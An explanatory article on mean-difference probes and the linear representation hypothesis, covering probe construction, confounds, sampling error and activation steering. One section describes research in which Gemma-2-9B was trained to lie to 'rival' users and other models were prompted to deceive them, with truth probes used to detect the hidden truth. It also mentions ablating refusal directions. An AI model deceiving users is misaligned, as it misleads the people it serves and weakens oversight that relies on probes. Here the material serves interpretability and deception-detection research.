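# Mean-difference probes and the linear representation hypothesis: when linear probes underestimate the features a model uses

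## What a mean-difference probe is and what it assumes

A mean-difference probe is a simple tool for studying how a neural network represents a concept. An investigator gathers inputs that have the concept, such as texts in French, and inputs that lack it, such as texts in English. They record the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on each input, then subtract one group's average from the other's. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The investigator can score new inputs by how far their activations lie along this direction, or shift the network's activations along it and see whether the output changes. The probe is also called difference in means, DiffMean or the mass-mean direction.

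The method works to the extent that the network stores the concept as a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. When this assumption fails, the probe can detect little or no trace of a concept that the network uses.

### Activations, directions and a small example

Most research on these probes concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as two steps. An attention step moves information between token positions, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms the vector at each position. Both steps take their input through a linear map (multiplication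 by a matrix) and add their output back to the vector through another. The residual stream is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and token position. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of several units that run in parallel within the attention step, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. Heads can therefore write to separate subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) without interfering with one another. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer writes to a subspace stays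 there until another layer deletes it.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and may use to compute its output, such as the language of a text or whether a film review is favourable. A probe predicts a feature from activations. The usual kind is a trained probe, a linear classifier or regression that an optimiser fits to labelled examples. A mean-difference probe is computed without an optimiser. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs. Examples are steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation, which removes the activation's component along a direction.

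Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two French texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two English texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The French mean is (4, 2), the English mean is (1, 2), and the mean-difference direction is their difference, (3, 0). A new text's score is the dot product of its activation and the direction, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 2), scores 7.5, which can be the threshold. A text at (4, 7) scores 12, so it is classified as French. Adding the direction to an English text at (1, 1) steers it to (4, 1), in the region of the French texts. Ablating the direction from (5, 3) gives (0, 3), which leaves the second number unchanged, whatever it encodes.

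This arithmetic returns a vector for any data, but the vector is meaningful only if adding the concept shifts the activation in roughly the same direction whatever else the text is about. If the French texts had been at (−4, 2) and (6, 2), on either side of the English ones, both groups would have had a mean of (1, 2) and the difference would have been zero, even though the groups don't overlap.

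### What "linear representation" means

The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common only recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They trace the surge to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper which proposed that networks represent input features as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two readings of this claim: in the strong form, every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, while in the weak form, some are.

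The strong form has counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers. The weak form is very hard to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Neither form is much help to someone building a probe, because the strong form would justify the method for every concept if it were true, but the weak form doesn't establish that the method works for any particular concept.

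The word "linear" needs unpacking as well. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis a piece of "widely believed folk wisdom", and recounts giving up the question of whether it is true in order to ask what it means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use:

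- Subspace: the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe on the activation gives the probability that the concept takes a certain value.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their contribution was to prove how these connect. Write λ(x) for the model's last activation on a text x, and γ(y) for the vector that the unembedding holds for a word y. The probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Take the ratio for two words and its logarithm, and the normalising terms cancel:

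log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for all male–female word pairs point the same way, along a direction γ_W, then the log-odds for every pair are a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W. One direction therefore serves as a linear probe for the concept across all pairs, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. Steering adds a different vector, λ_W, to the activation. This vector must have a positive dot product with γ_W, so that adding it favours "queen" over "king". It must also have a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist).

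The vector that reads a concept generally differs from the vector that changes it, because the two satisfy different conditions. Park and colleagues relate them through a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and theirs puts independently variable concepts at right angles. Training does not determine this rule, because multiplying all word vectors by any invertible matrix and all activations by its inverse transpose can change the angles but leaves every output probability the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the idea as a change of coordinates that preserves the model's outputs. In the right coordinates, the reading vector and the steering vector coincide.

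To find those coordinates, "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" assumes that the values of two independently variable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. The inner product then comes from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. This leaves one free scale factor per dimension, which the paper sets to one without a principled reason.

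The average difference between activations, taken over texts that differ only in the concept, estimates the concept's steering vector. A mean-difference probe uses this vector to read the concept as well, which assumes that the vectors for steering and reading are the same, but they may not be in a model's raw coordinates.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of paired words, which makes it a mean-difference direction. Word pairs left out of the average aligned with the direction far better than random pairs did, for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part. The French–Spanish direction, built from single words, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction had no predictive power on that task. The directions could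 also steer the model. After "Long live the", its top prediction was "king", but as they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the top prediction and "king" dropped out of the top five.

The evidence about angles is weaker than the evidence about probing and steering. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the reported right angles occur practically everywhere, including places where they should not. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others later extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, and tested the extended definitions on more than 900 concepts.

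### Why the theory stops at the last layer

Every step of the derivation relies on the softmax formula, which applies only to the activation just before the unembedding. An activation in an intermediate layer reaches the output only through further attention and MLP steps, which are nonlinear, so its effect on the log-odds is not a dot product. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address these activations.

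Most people who build probes use the middle layers, for good reason. Lee and colleagues survey experiments on sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and other features in which linear probes and steering work best around the middle of the network; in one 28-layer model, the best layer was the 15th. The nonlinear representations they collect came most often from the last layer. Theory and experiment thus support linearity in different layers, which the survey lists as an open problem.

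The survey's appendix gives a link between steering and reading that holds at any layer. If one reads a feature by taking the activation's dot product with v and steers by adding αv, the reading rises by α times the squared length of v. This would also hold for a random v, so although it guarantees that the probe's reading will change, it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour will change accordingly.

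### Why concepts might be linear anyway

The oldest evidence predates transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors approximately follow arithmetic, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The pattern does not hold consistently. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the questions on tests of such analogies, but Lee and colleagues note that it solved less than 30% on a larger benchmark.

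A second argument starts from the architecture. Layers exchange information through linear maps, so a feature that one layer passes to another should be readable by a linear map. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem that any feature the model decodes through a linear interface must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem relies heavily on its premise, since it covers only features that are already linearly decodable.

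They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in some training runs, where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a regular circular pattern. Guessing among 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time, so even the failing probes extracted some information, though far less than the model used.

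Ordinary transformers have a linear output layer, but the MLP steps between their layers are nonlinear readers much like the one in that experiment. This is the main objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note on the architecture. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream is a sum. But if one adds a vector at some layer, every later layer responds nonlinearly, and the final effect is not a simple function of the vector. Even a network without a residual stream could be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with weights of zero on all but the most recent. The note concludes that steering and similar methods have to be justified by their empirical results. That seems right, because additive structure makes linear methods plausible but is not evidence for any particular direction.

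The third argument concerns learning. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some of them (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), and the full set determines the next word. When a context does fix gender, the model has to drive the probability of the wrong word towards zero, for "king" against "queen", "man" against "woman" and every other pair. For each pair this amounts to a small classification problem, in which the difference between the two word vectors must separate male contexts from female ones. Gradient descent converges to the unique separating direction with the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every pair, so all the differences end up parallel.

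The proof isolates this subproblem and holds the context vectors fixed, whereas real training changes them. Like the theory of Park and colleagues, it concerns the last layer. A related result suggests that linearity in that layer is not specific to one training run. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem showing that, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

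*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses mean differences to study how parallel they become in practice. In a network that sees red and blue squares and circles, one difference is the mean activation of red squares minus that of red circles, and the other is the same calculation for the blue shapes. The cosine of the angle between them is α, so at α = 1 shape has the same direction in both colours. A shape probe built on red examples misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about Φ(−α·u/2σ), where u is the distance between the blue class means, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With u equal to 4σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. A mean-difference probe can therefore work on the examples used to build it but do no better than chance on another set, even though the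 concept is present in both.

In their solvable linear networks, α settles at 1 only if the inputs or the training targets are free of interaction between shape and colour, and the targets of next-word prediction can contain such interaction. They also prove that two common types of nonlinearity never strengthen the alignment in very wide two-layer networks, and generally weaken it. They tested the prediction on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, with 18 bilingual concepts such as English–Spanish. Switching off the nonlinearity in the preceding MLP step raised α for all 18. Probes generalised as well or better for 17 of them, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

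### A family of claims

Two 2026 papers, a survey and a position paper, argue that the linear representation hypothesis as usually stated is too loose to be simply true or false. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only when it names a model, a place in that model, a feature and a dataset. The answer can change if any of these changes. For example, a linear probe on an Othello-playing model predicted the board state well only after researchers redefined the probe's target. Work reviewed in the survey found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The survey defines a feature as linearly represented if some linear function predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Showing that the model uses the representation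 also requires an intervention that produces the corresponding change in output. Many papers instead justify linear methods by citing the general hypothesis, and rely on results from other layers and features.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a related mathematical point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A mean difference is a displacement between two points in activation space, while a trained probe is a readout that turns an activation into a number. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length. If we measure the first coordinate in units half as large, the first number in every activation doubles, and so does the first number in the mean difference, but the probe's first weight has to halve to give the same score. The angle between the two vectors therefore depends on a choice of units that has nothing to do with the concept.

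Yao and colleagues use the example of a well-known study of refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. The study computed one mean difference and used it in two ways: adding it to activations, where its length matters, and ablating it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and the study counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider each operation valid, but they think the conclusion drawn from the two together is stronger than either supports.

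*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how using a feature's displacement as its readout can cause errors. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature vectors, with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". If happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, the mean difference for "cat" is exactly (1, 0). Used as a readout, this vector gives a happy text without a cat a cat score of 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) is a better cat probe because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector.

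Overlap of this kind is hard to avoid when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(m/k), while linear probes need a number that grows almost as fast as the square of k. A layer can therefore store features as an exact linear sum and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read all of them accurately.

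### Three questions, and three ways to underestimate

People often confuse three questions about probes: whether the information is present in the activation, so that some function, however complicated, could recover it; whether a linear function can read it; and whether the model uses it. A high score from a mean-difference probe shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but not that the model uses it. A low score leaves the first two questions open, because the mean difference is only one of many linear functions. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But a more powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activation already makes available.

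Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. A network can carry information that a probe reads easily but no later layer uses, and it can depend on information that a linear probe barely detects, as in the experiment on division modulo 97. Only an intervention directly tests whether the model uses information, and an intervention along one direction tests only that direction.

An investigator who relies on linear methods can underestimate a feature in three ways.

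A probe underestimates a feature when it predicts the feature less well than the activation would allow. The activation may represent the feature nonlinearly, or it may represent it linearly but in a direction that the mean difference misses because other features interfere.

Steering or ablation underestimates a feature's causal effect when it changes the model's behaviour less than the feature itself does. The probe's direction may cover only part of what later layers respond to, or the model may hold a second copy of the information at another layer or token position that the intervention doesn't change.

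Finding only part of a mechanism is harder to notice, because the probe can still predict well and steering along its direction can still change the output. The investigator may then mistake that direction for the model's whole representation. In the refusal study, the two interventions showed that the model's behaviour depends on the identified direction, but they could not rule out that it also depends on others.

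## Choosing the examples and computing the direction

To build a mean-difference probe, an investigator first decides which examples have the concept and which do not. The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, so it reflects any average difference between them, including unintended ones. Poor labels or carelessly chosen examples can therefore hide a feature that the network represents linearly, or produce a direction for something else.

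### Defining the concept

The clearest case where the choice of labels determined a probe's result comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on random legal games, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network tracked the board, they trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to below 2%. They concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

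Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network with a different label. Instead of a disc's colour, their probes predicted whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their accuracies were:

| Probe | Earliest activations | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
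| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state would score 61.8%, so the linear colour probes extracted little information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for the new label, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones.

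Colour labels fail because the information lies along a single direction whose relation to colour flips with every move. Suppose the network adds a vector m for a disc that is "mine" and −m for one that is "yours". A black disc then contributes m on black's turns and −m on white's turns, and a white disc does the opposite. Over equal numbers of black's and white's turns, both average to zero, so the mean difference between black and white is also zero. On black's turns alone, the difference would be 2m.

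Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the state of one square by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector at every layer, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, there were about 2.7 errors per position. Flipping a disc cut them to 0.10, and erasing one cut them to 0.02. These results were at least as good as those from the more complicated edits that Li and colleagues had made with a nonlinear probe.

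Even this well-supported label did not explain the whole mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a second, simpler method when few squares are empty. Steering still worked in such positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so its success would not have revealed the second method.

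When a linear probe performs poorly, it makes sense to ask what the network would need to compute for its task before concluding that a feature is nonlinear. In Othello, for example, whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent, and the rules are the same for both colours.

### Building matched examples

After defining the concept, researchers usually write minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to generate 100 subjects for each concept and a template to turn each subject into two sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Because chefs appear equally often on both sides, whatever the network represents about chefs largely cancels in the subtraction.

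Besides the emotion, the two examples still differ in their final word. The residual stream at that position starts from the word's vector, so a direction computed there partly encodes the word "happy" itself. Indirect wording guards against this. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds its direction for Paris partly from sentences that never name the city, such as one about "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands".

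Unmatched examples bring in larger confounds. If most of the old people in a set of examples are men, the direction for age will also encode gender. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates this problem with image generation. The model's answers can also be a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. An investigator looking for a direction for sound reasoning might subtract the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes. The difference would mostly encode the model's answer, because on contradictory sentences the model succeeds almost exactly when it answers "contradiction". The remedies the paper lists include balancing successes and failures within each class and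 swapping the labels in the template.

Automatic filters catch some of these problems. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a system that builds contrasting word lists, removes lists that leak the target word, are unbalanced or nearly duplicate another list. It also drops any pair of lists that a linear probe separates with an AUROC below 0.70. (AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) About 130 of every 500 candidates remain. The AUROC filter is useful for someone who wants a working steering vector, but it biases a study of how a model represents concepts, because it discards the cases where the linear method fails and so inflates the success rate among what remains.

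### When two labels agree on every example

Even when a set of examples is balanced in all these ways, it can be unclear what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to show this. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns two new letters to stand for 0 and 1, so no letter always means the same answer. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it lied on every rival trial tested.

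Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe, a logistic regression on the activation just before the answer, using only ally trials. On held-out rival trials, its AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A new probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three training runs. The true bit had therefore been linearly readable throughout, and the first probe's low score did not show that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

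The first probe failed because the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same on ally trials, so those examples don't determine which one the probe should track. On rival trials the two are opposites, so any probe's AUROCs for the truth and the required answer must add up to one. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore means 0.994 for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

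A mean-difference probe is just as vulnerable. The bit and the required answer match on every ally trial, so labelling by either gives the same groups and the same means. Suppose an activation contains t when the bit is 1 and −t when it is 0, plus a when the required answer is 1 and −a when it is 0, with t and a at right angles. On ally trials the mean difference is 2(t + a). On a rival trial with bit 1, the activation is t − a and its score is 2(|t|² − |a|²). With bit 0, the score has the opposite sign. If a is longer than t, the probe therefore scores every rival trial with bit 0 above every one with bit 1. If the mean difference is instead computed from equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the a terms cancel and it equals 2t.

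Ordinary validation does not catch the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu used differently worded prompts to tell Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe refitted on that prompt and a probe carried over from a reference prompt both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had one of 0.986. Distinguishing the two probes required examples on which the candidate labels disagree.

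The mixed probe was trained on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probe, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers. This makes simple copying less likely, but no model lied reliably in that version. Jayabahu finds that a truth probe scoring below chance does not by itself show that the truth is missing, but doesn't claim that aliasing explains earlier reports of such scores.

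Aliasing also complicates steering. In the inferred-bit version, Jayabahu pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-14B along the ally-only direction and recorded how often it told a rival the truth. Switching from a negative push to an equally large positive one raised the rate from 53% to 69% when the true bit was 1 and lowered it from 19% to 11% when the true bit was 0. The positive push made the answer "1" more likely in both cases. With Gemma and the stated bit, a strong enough push at layer 24 made every answer true when the bit was 1 and every answer false when it was 0. Average accuracy over equal numbers of the two cases would be 50%, so an investigator who looked only at changes in the average could miss that the push completely controls the answer. Jayabahu therefore recommends splitting results by the true label.

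The mixed direction was better than the ally-only direction for reading the truth from the model, but steering along it changed the model's answers less. At layer 32 of a Gemma model instructed to deceive, steering along the ally-only direction varied the rate of truthful answers for bit 1 between 16% and 93%, while steering along the mixed direction varied it only between 37% and 52%.

### Token position, layer and scale

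The investigator must also choose where to record the activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, where attention can have gathered information from all the earlier tokens. For each behaviour, it takes about 50 pairs of prompts, subtracts the two activations in each pair, averages the differences, and scales the average to unit length. For matched pairs, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the same mean-difference direction as before.

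Another option is to append an answer and record the activation at the answer token. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of prompt on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some prompts had an appended answer, some had explicit instructions and some had worked examples. They produced different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. This is a reason to be cautious about calling any one of them the model's direction for the behaviour.

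A token position should also play the same role in every model being compared. The third token from the end plays different roles in Llama and Gemma because Llama's chat format puts more tokens between the user's message and the reply than Gemma's does.

Researchers usually choose the layer empirically. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to compute a mean difference at every layer and candidate token position and then select one. If researchers use the same data to select the direction and to measure its performance, the result will be too favourable, because the best of many noisy candidates scores well partly by chance.

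Dividing the vector by its length doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. It matters for steering because activations differ in size from layer to layer. In one of the models in Jayabahu's study, the median length of an activation grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. A steering push of length 83 would be as long as the median activation at layer 8, but only about a tenth as long as the median at layer 40. Expressing the push as a multiple of the typical activation length makes layers and models easier to compare. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* compares raw with normalised activations, and a fixed layer with one chosen on held-out data, to examine how such choices can create an apparent trend in steerability across model scales.

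### Holding out data

The final evaluation needs examples that played no part in computing the direction or choosing the layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a linear direction for correct answers on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive raised the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. The same procedure changed the share by −0.8 points with a random direction and by −0.3 points with a direction at right angles to the fitted one, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Random directions are a useful control because any large enough push can change a model's output.

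When several rows of data come from the same question or template, they may need to be held out together. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, a probe for whether the model had obeyed an instruction to lie scored 0.736 when rows from the same games appeared in both the fitting and test data, but 0.365 when entire games and wordings were held out. The two splits also differed in size and composition, so the overlap may not account for the whole gap, but only the second score measures performance on new material.

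### How many examples it takes

Sampling error is another reason to hold out data, and it is large when activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose that, within each class, each of the d dimensions has independent noise with variance σ². The mean of n examples then has noise with variance σ²/n in each dimension, and subtracting two such means doubles the variance to 2σ²/n. Summing over dimensions, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true mean differences is 2dσ²/n.

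Nearly all of this error is at right angles to δ, since δ is only one direction among thousands. By Pythagoras, the estimate's squared length is about |δ|² + 2dσ²/n, and the cosine of its angle to the truth is

cos ≈ |δ| / √(|δ|² + 2dσ²/n)

For activations with 4,096 dimensions, unit variance in each dimension and a true mean difference of length 5, the squared error with 100 examples per class is 2 × 4,096/100 ≈ 82. The cosine between the estimated and true differences is 5/√(25 + 82) ≈ 0.48, and more than three quarters of the estimate's squared length is noise. With 1,000 examples per class, the squared error falls to about 8.2 and the cosine rises to 0.87.

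Such a noisy vector can still be a good detector, so a high score on held-out data doesn't guarantee an accurate direction. If the noise is Gaussian, the direction with a cosine of 0.48 separates the class means of new examples by about 2.4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96. Using the vector for an intervention is riskier, because most of what it adds to or removes from an activation is unrelated to the concept.

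The score on the fitting data is uninformative here. Even with no true difference between the classes, 100 examples per class would give a mean-difference vector of length √82 ≈ 9. Along that vector, the two classes of fitting examples would be about nine standard deviations apart, giving an AUROC of essentially 1.

Pairing examples that share content reduces the noise in the mean difference. If the noise in the two members of a pair has correlation r in every dimension, the variance of the mean difference is multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.9, 100 matched pairs give the same variance as 1,000 unmatched examples per class.

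In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) measured separations much larger than 5 in a small Qwen model with 1,536 dimensions. The means for harmful and harmless prompts were 33 to 61 standard deviations apart, depending on the layer. Two directions computed from separate halves of the 256 prompts per class would have a cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.994. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so some of the distance between the means may reflect style rather than harmfulness. Varshney argues that a reported similarity between two estimated directions means little without the number of examples used to estimate them. For example, a published cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after compressing a model might be no higher than the cosine between two estimates from the same model.

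Subtler behaviours need more data. Braun computed directions from random subsets of each behaviour's pairs and compared them with the direction from all 500. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the full set contained each subset. Directions needed fewer pairs to converge when a behaviour's individual pairs pointed the same way, and those behaviours were also easier to steer. Slow convergence can therefore suggest that a behaviour has no single direction, as well as that there is too little data.

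More examples always reduce the sampling error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance contributed by a random sample falls in proportion to one over its size, without assuming equal noise in every dimension. When more examples are hard to get, denoising is an alternative:

- Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They keep the components that differ most between the two classes and compute the mean difference from those.
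- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) projects the mean difference onto a subspace chosen to preserve variation in the target class while suppressing variation typical of other classes.
- *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates directions for the content of each question and projects them out, at the risk of removing part of the concept if the two overlap.

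The gains are mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested four settings of their method on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts per behaviour. The best setting beat the plain mean difference on five of the six. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it increased the behaviour by 26 percentage points, compared with 16 for the plain mean difference. But with only 50 prompts, each one accounts for two points, and picking the best of four settings favours the new method. Denoising also cannot fix aliasing, because a confound that differs between the classes is indistinguishable from signal.

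### Why the mean difference is a safe push

In a blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave a mathematical argument for choosing the mean difference over other directions, given enough good examples. The argument starts from the possibility that the investigator's labels are slightly wrong, because human labels for truth contain misconceptions or because the model may rely on a concept that is only correlated with the intended one. The aim is to find the direction that is safest to push along despite such errors.

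Let Z be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share with Z = 1. A linear predictor gives an activation x the score η(x) = β·x + α, and a loss function L(η, Z) penalises bad scores. The proof requires the loss to be convex and monotonic in the score, as the usual classifier losses are. Convex means that the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average. Monotonic means that a higher score never increases the loss when Z = 1 and never reduces it when Z = 0.

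The first theorem says that if a linear predictor has a lower expected loss than every constant guess, then β·δ > 0. To prove it, suppose the opposite, that β·δ ≤ 0:

1. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of the two classes. Their difference m₁ − m₀ equals β·δ, so m₁ ≤ m₀.
2. By convexity, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the loss. The expected loss is therefore at least p·L(m₁, 1) + (1 − p)·L(m₀, 0).
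3. The overall average score m lies between m₁ and m₀. Replacing m₁ with m raises the score where Z = 1, and replacing m₀ with m lowers it where Z = 0. By monotonicity, neither change can increase the loss, so the expected loss is at least p·L(m, 1) + (1 − p)·L(m, 0).
4. That last expression is the loss from always guessing m. The predictor is no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

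A second theorem supplies the converse. If β·δ > 0, some positive rescaling of β, with a suitable α, beats every constant.

Adding a unit vector u to an activation changes the predictor's score by β·u. The investigator doesn't know which β the model uses, only that it has a positive inner product with δ. Pushing along δ therefore raises the score for every possible β. Any other direction has a component at right angles to δ, and some allowed β points against that component strongly enough to lower the score. For example, suppose δ points along (1, 0) and the model uses β = (1, −2), which is allowed because its inner product with (1, 0) is positive. A push of (0.8, 0.6) lowers the score by 0.4, while a push of (1, 0) raises it by 1. EleutherAI's third theorem is that the mean difference is the best direction to push in the worst case.

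The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. The effect can be arbitrarily small because β may be nearly orthogonal to δ, so a weak steering result is compatible with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't identify which concept the push changes. In Jayabahu's ally trials, predictors for the truth and for the required answer both beat a constant predictor, and a push along the mean difference raises the output of both.

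It follows from the first theorem that if the two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor beats a constant, because δ is zero and so β·δ is zero for every β. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves this for any convex loss and any number of classes. For the standard cross-entropy loss, it also proves the converse, that the class means are equal if no linear predictor beats a constant. So when a mean-difference probe fails because the true class means are equal, as they are for exclusive-or patterns, a trained linear probe fails too.

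The corollary is about expected loss, and AUROC can behave differently, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positive examples score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet a positive example outranks a negative one 90% of the time. Classes with equal means across a whole population can also differ within subgroups. After He and colleagues equalised the average representations of chest X-rays with and without a chest tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, in the Othello probes, black and white discs are nearly indistinguishable over all turns but easy to separate on black's turns alone.

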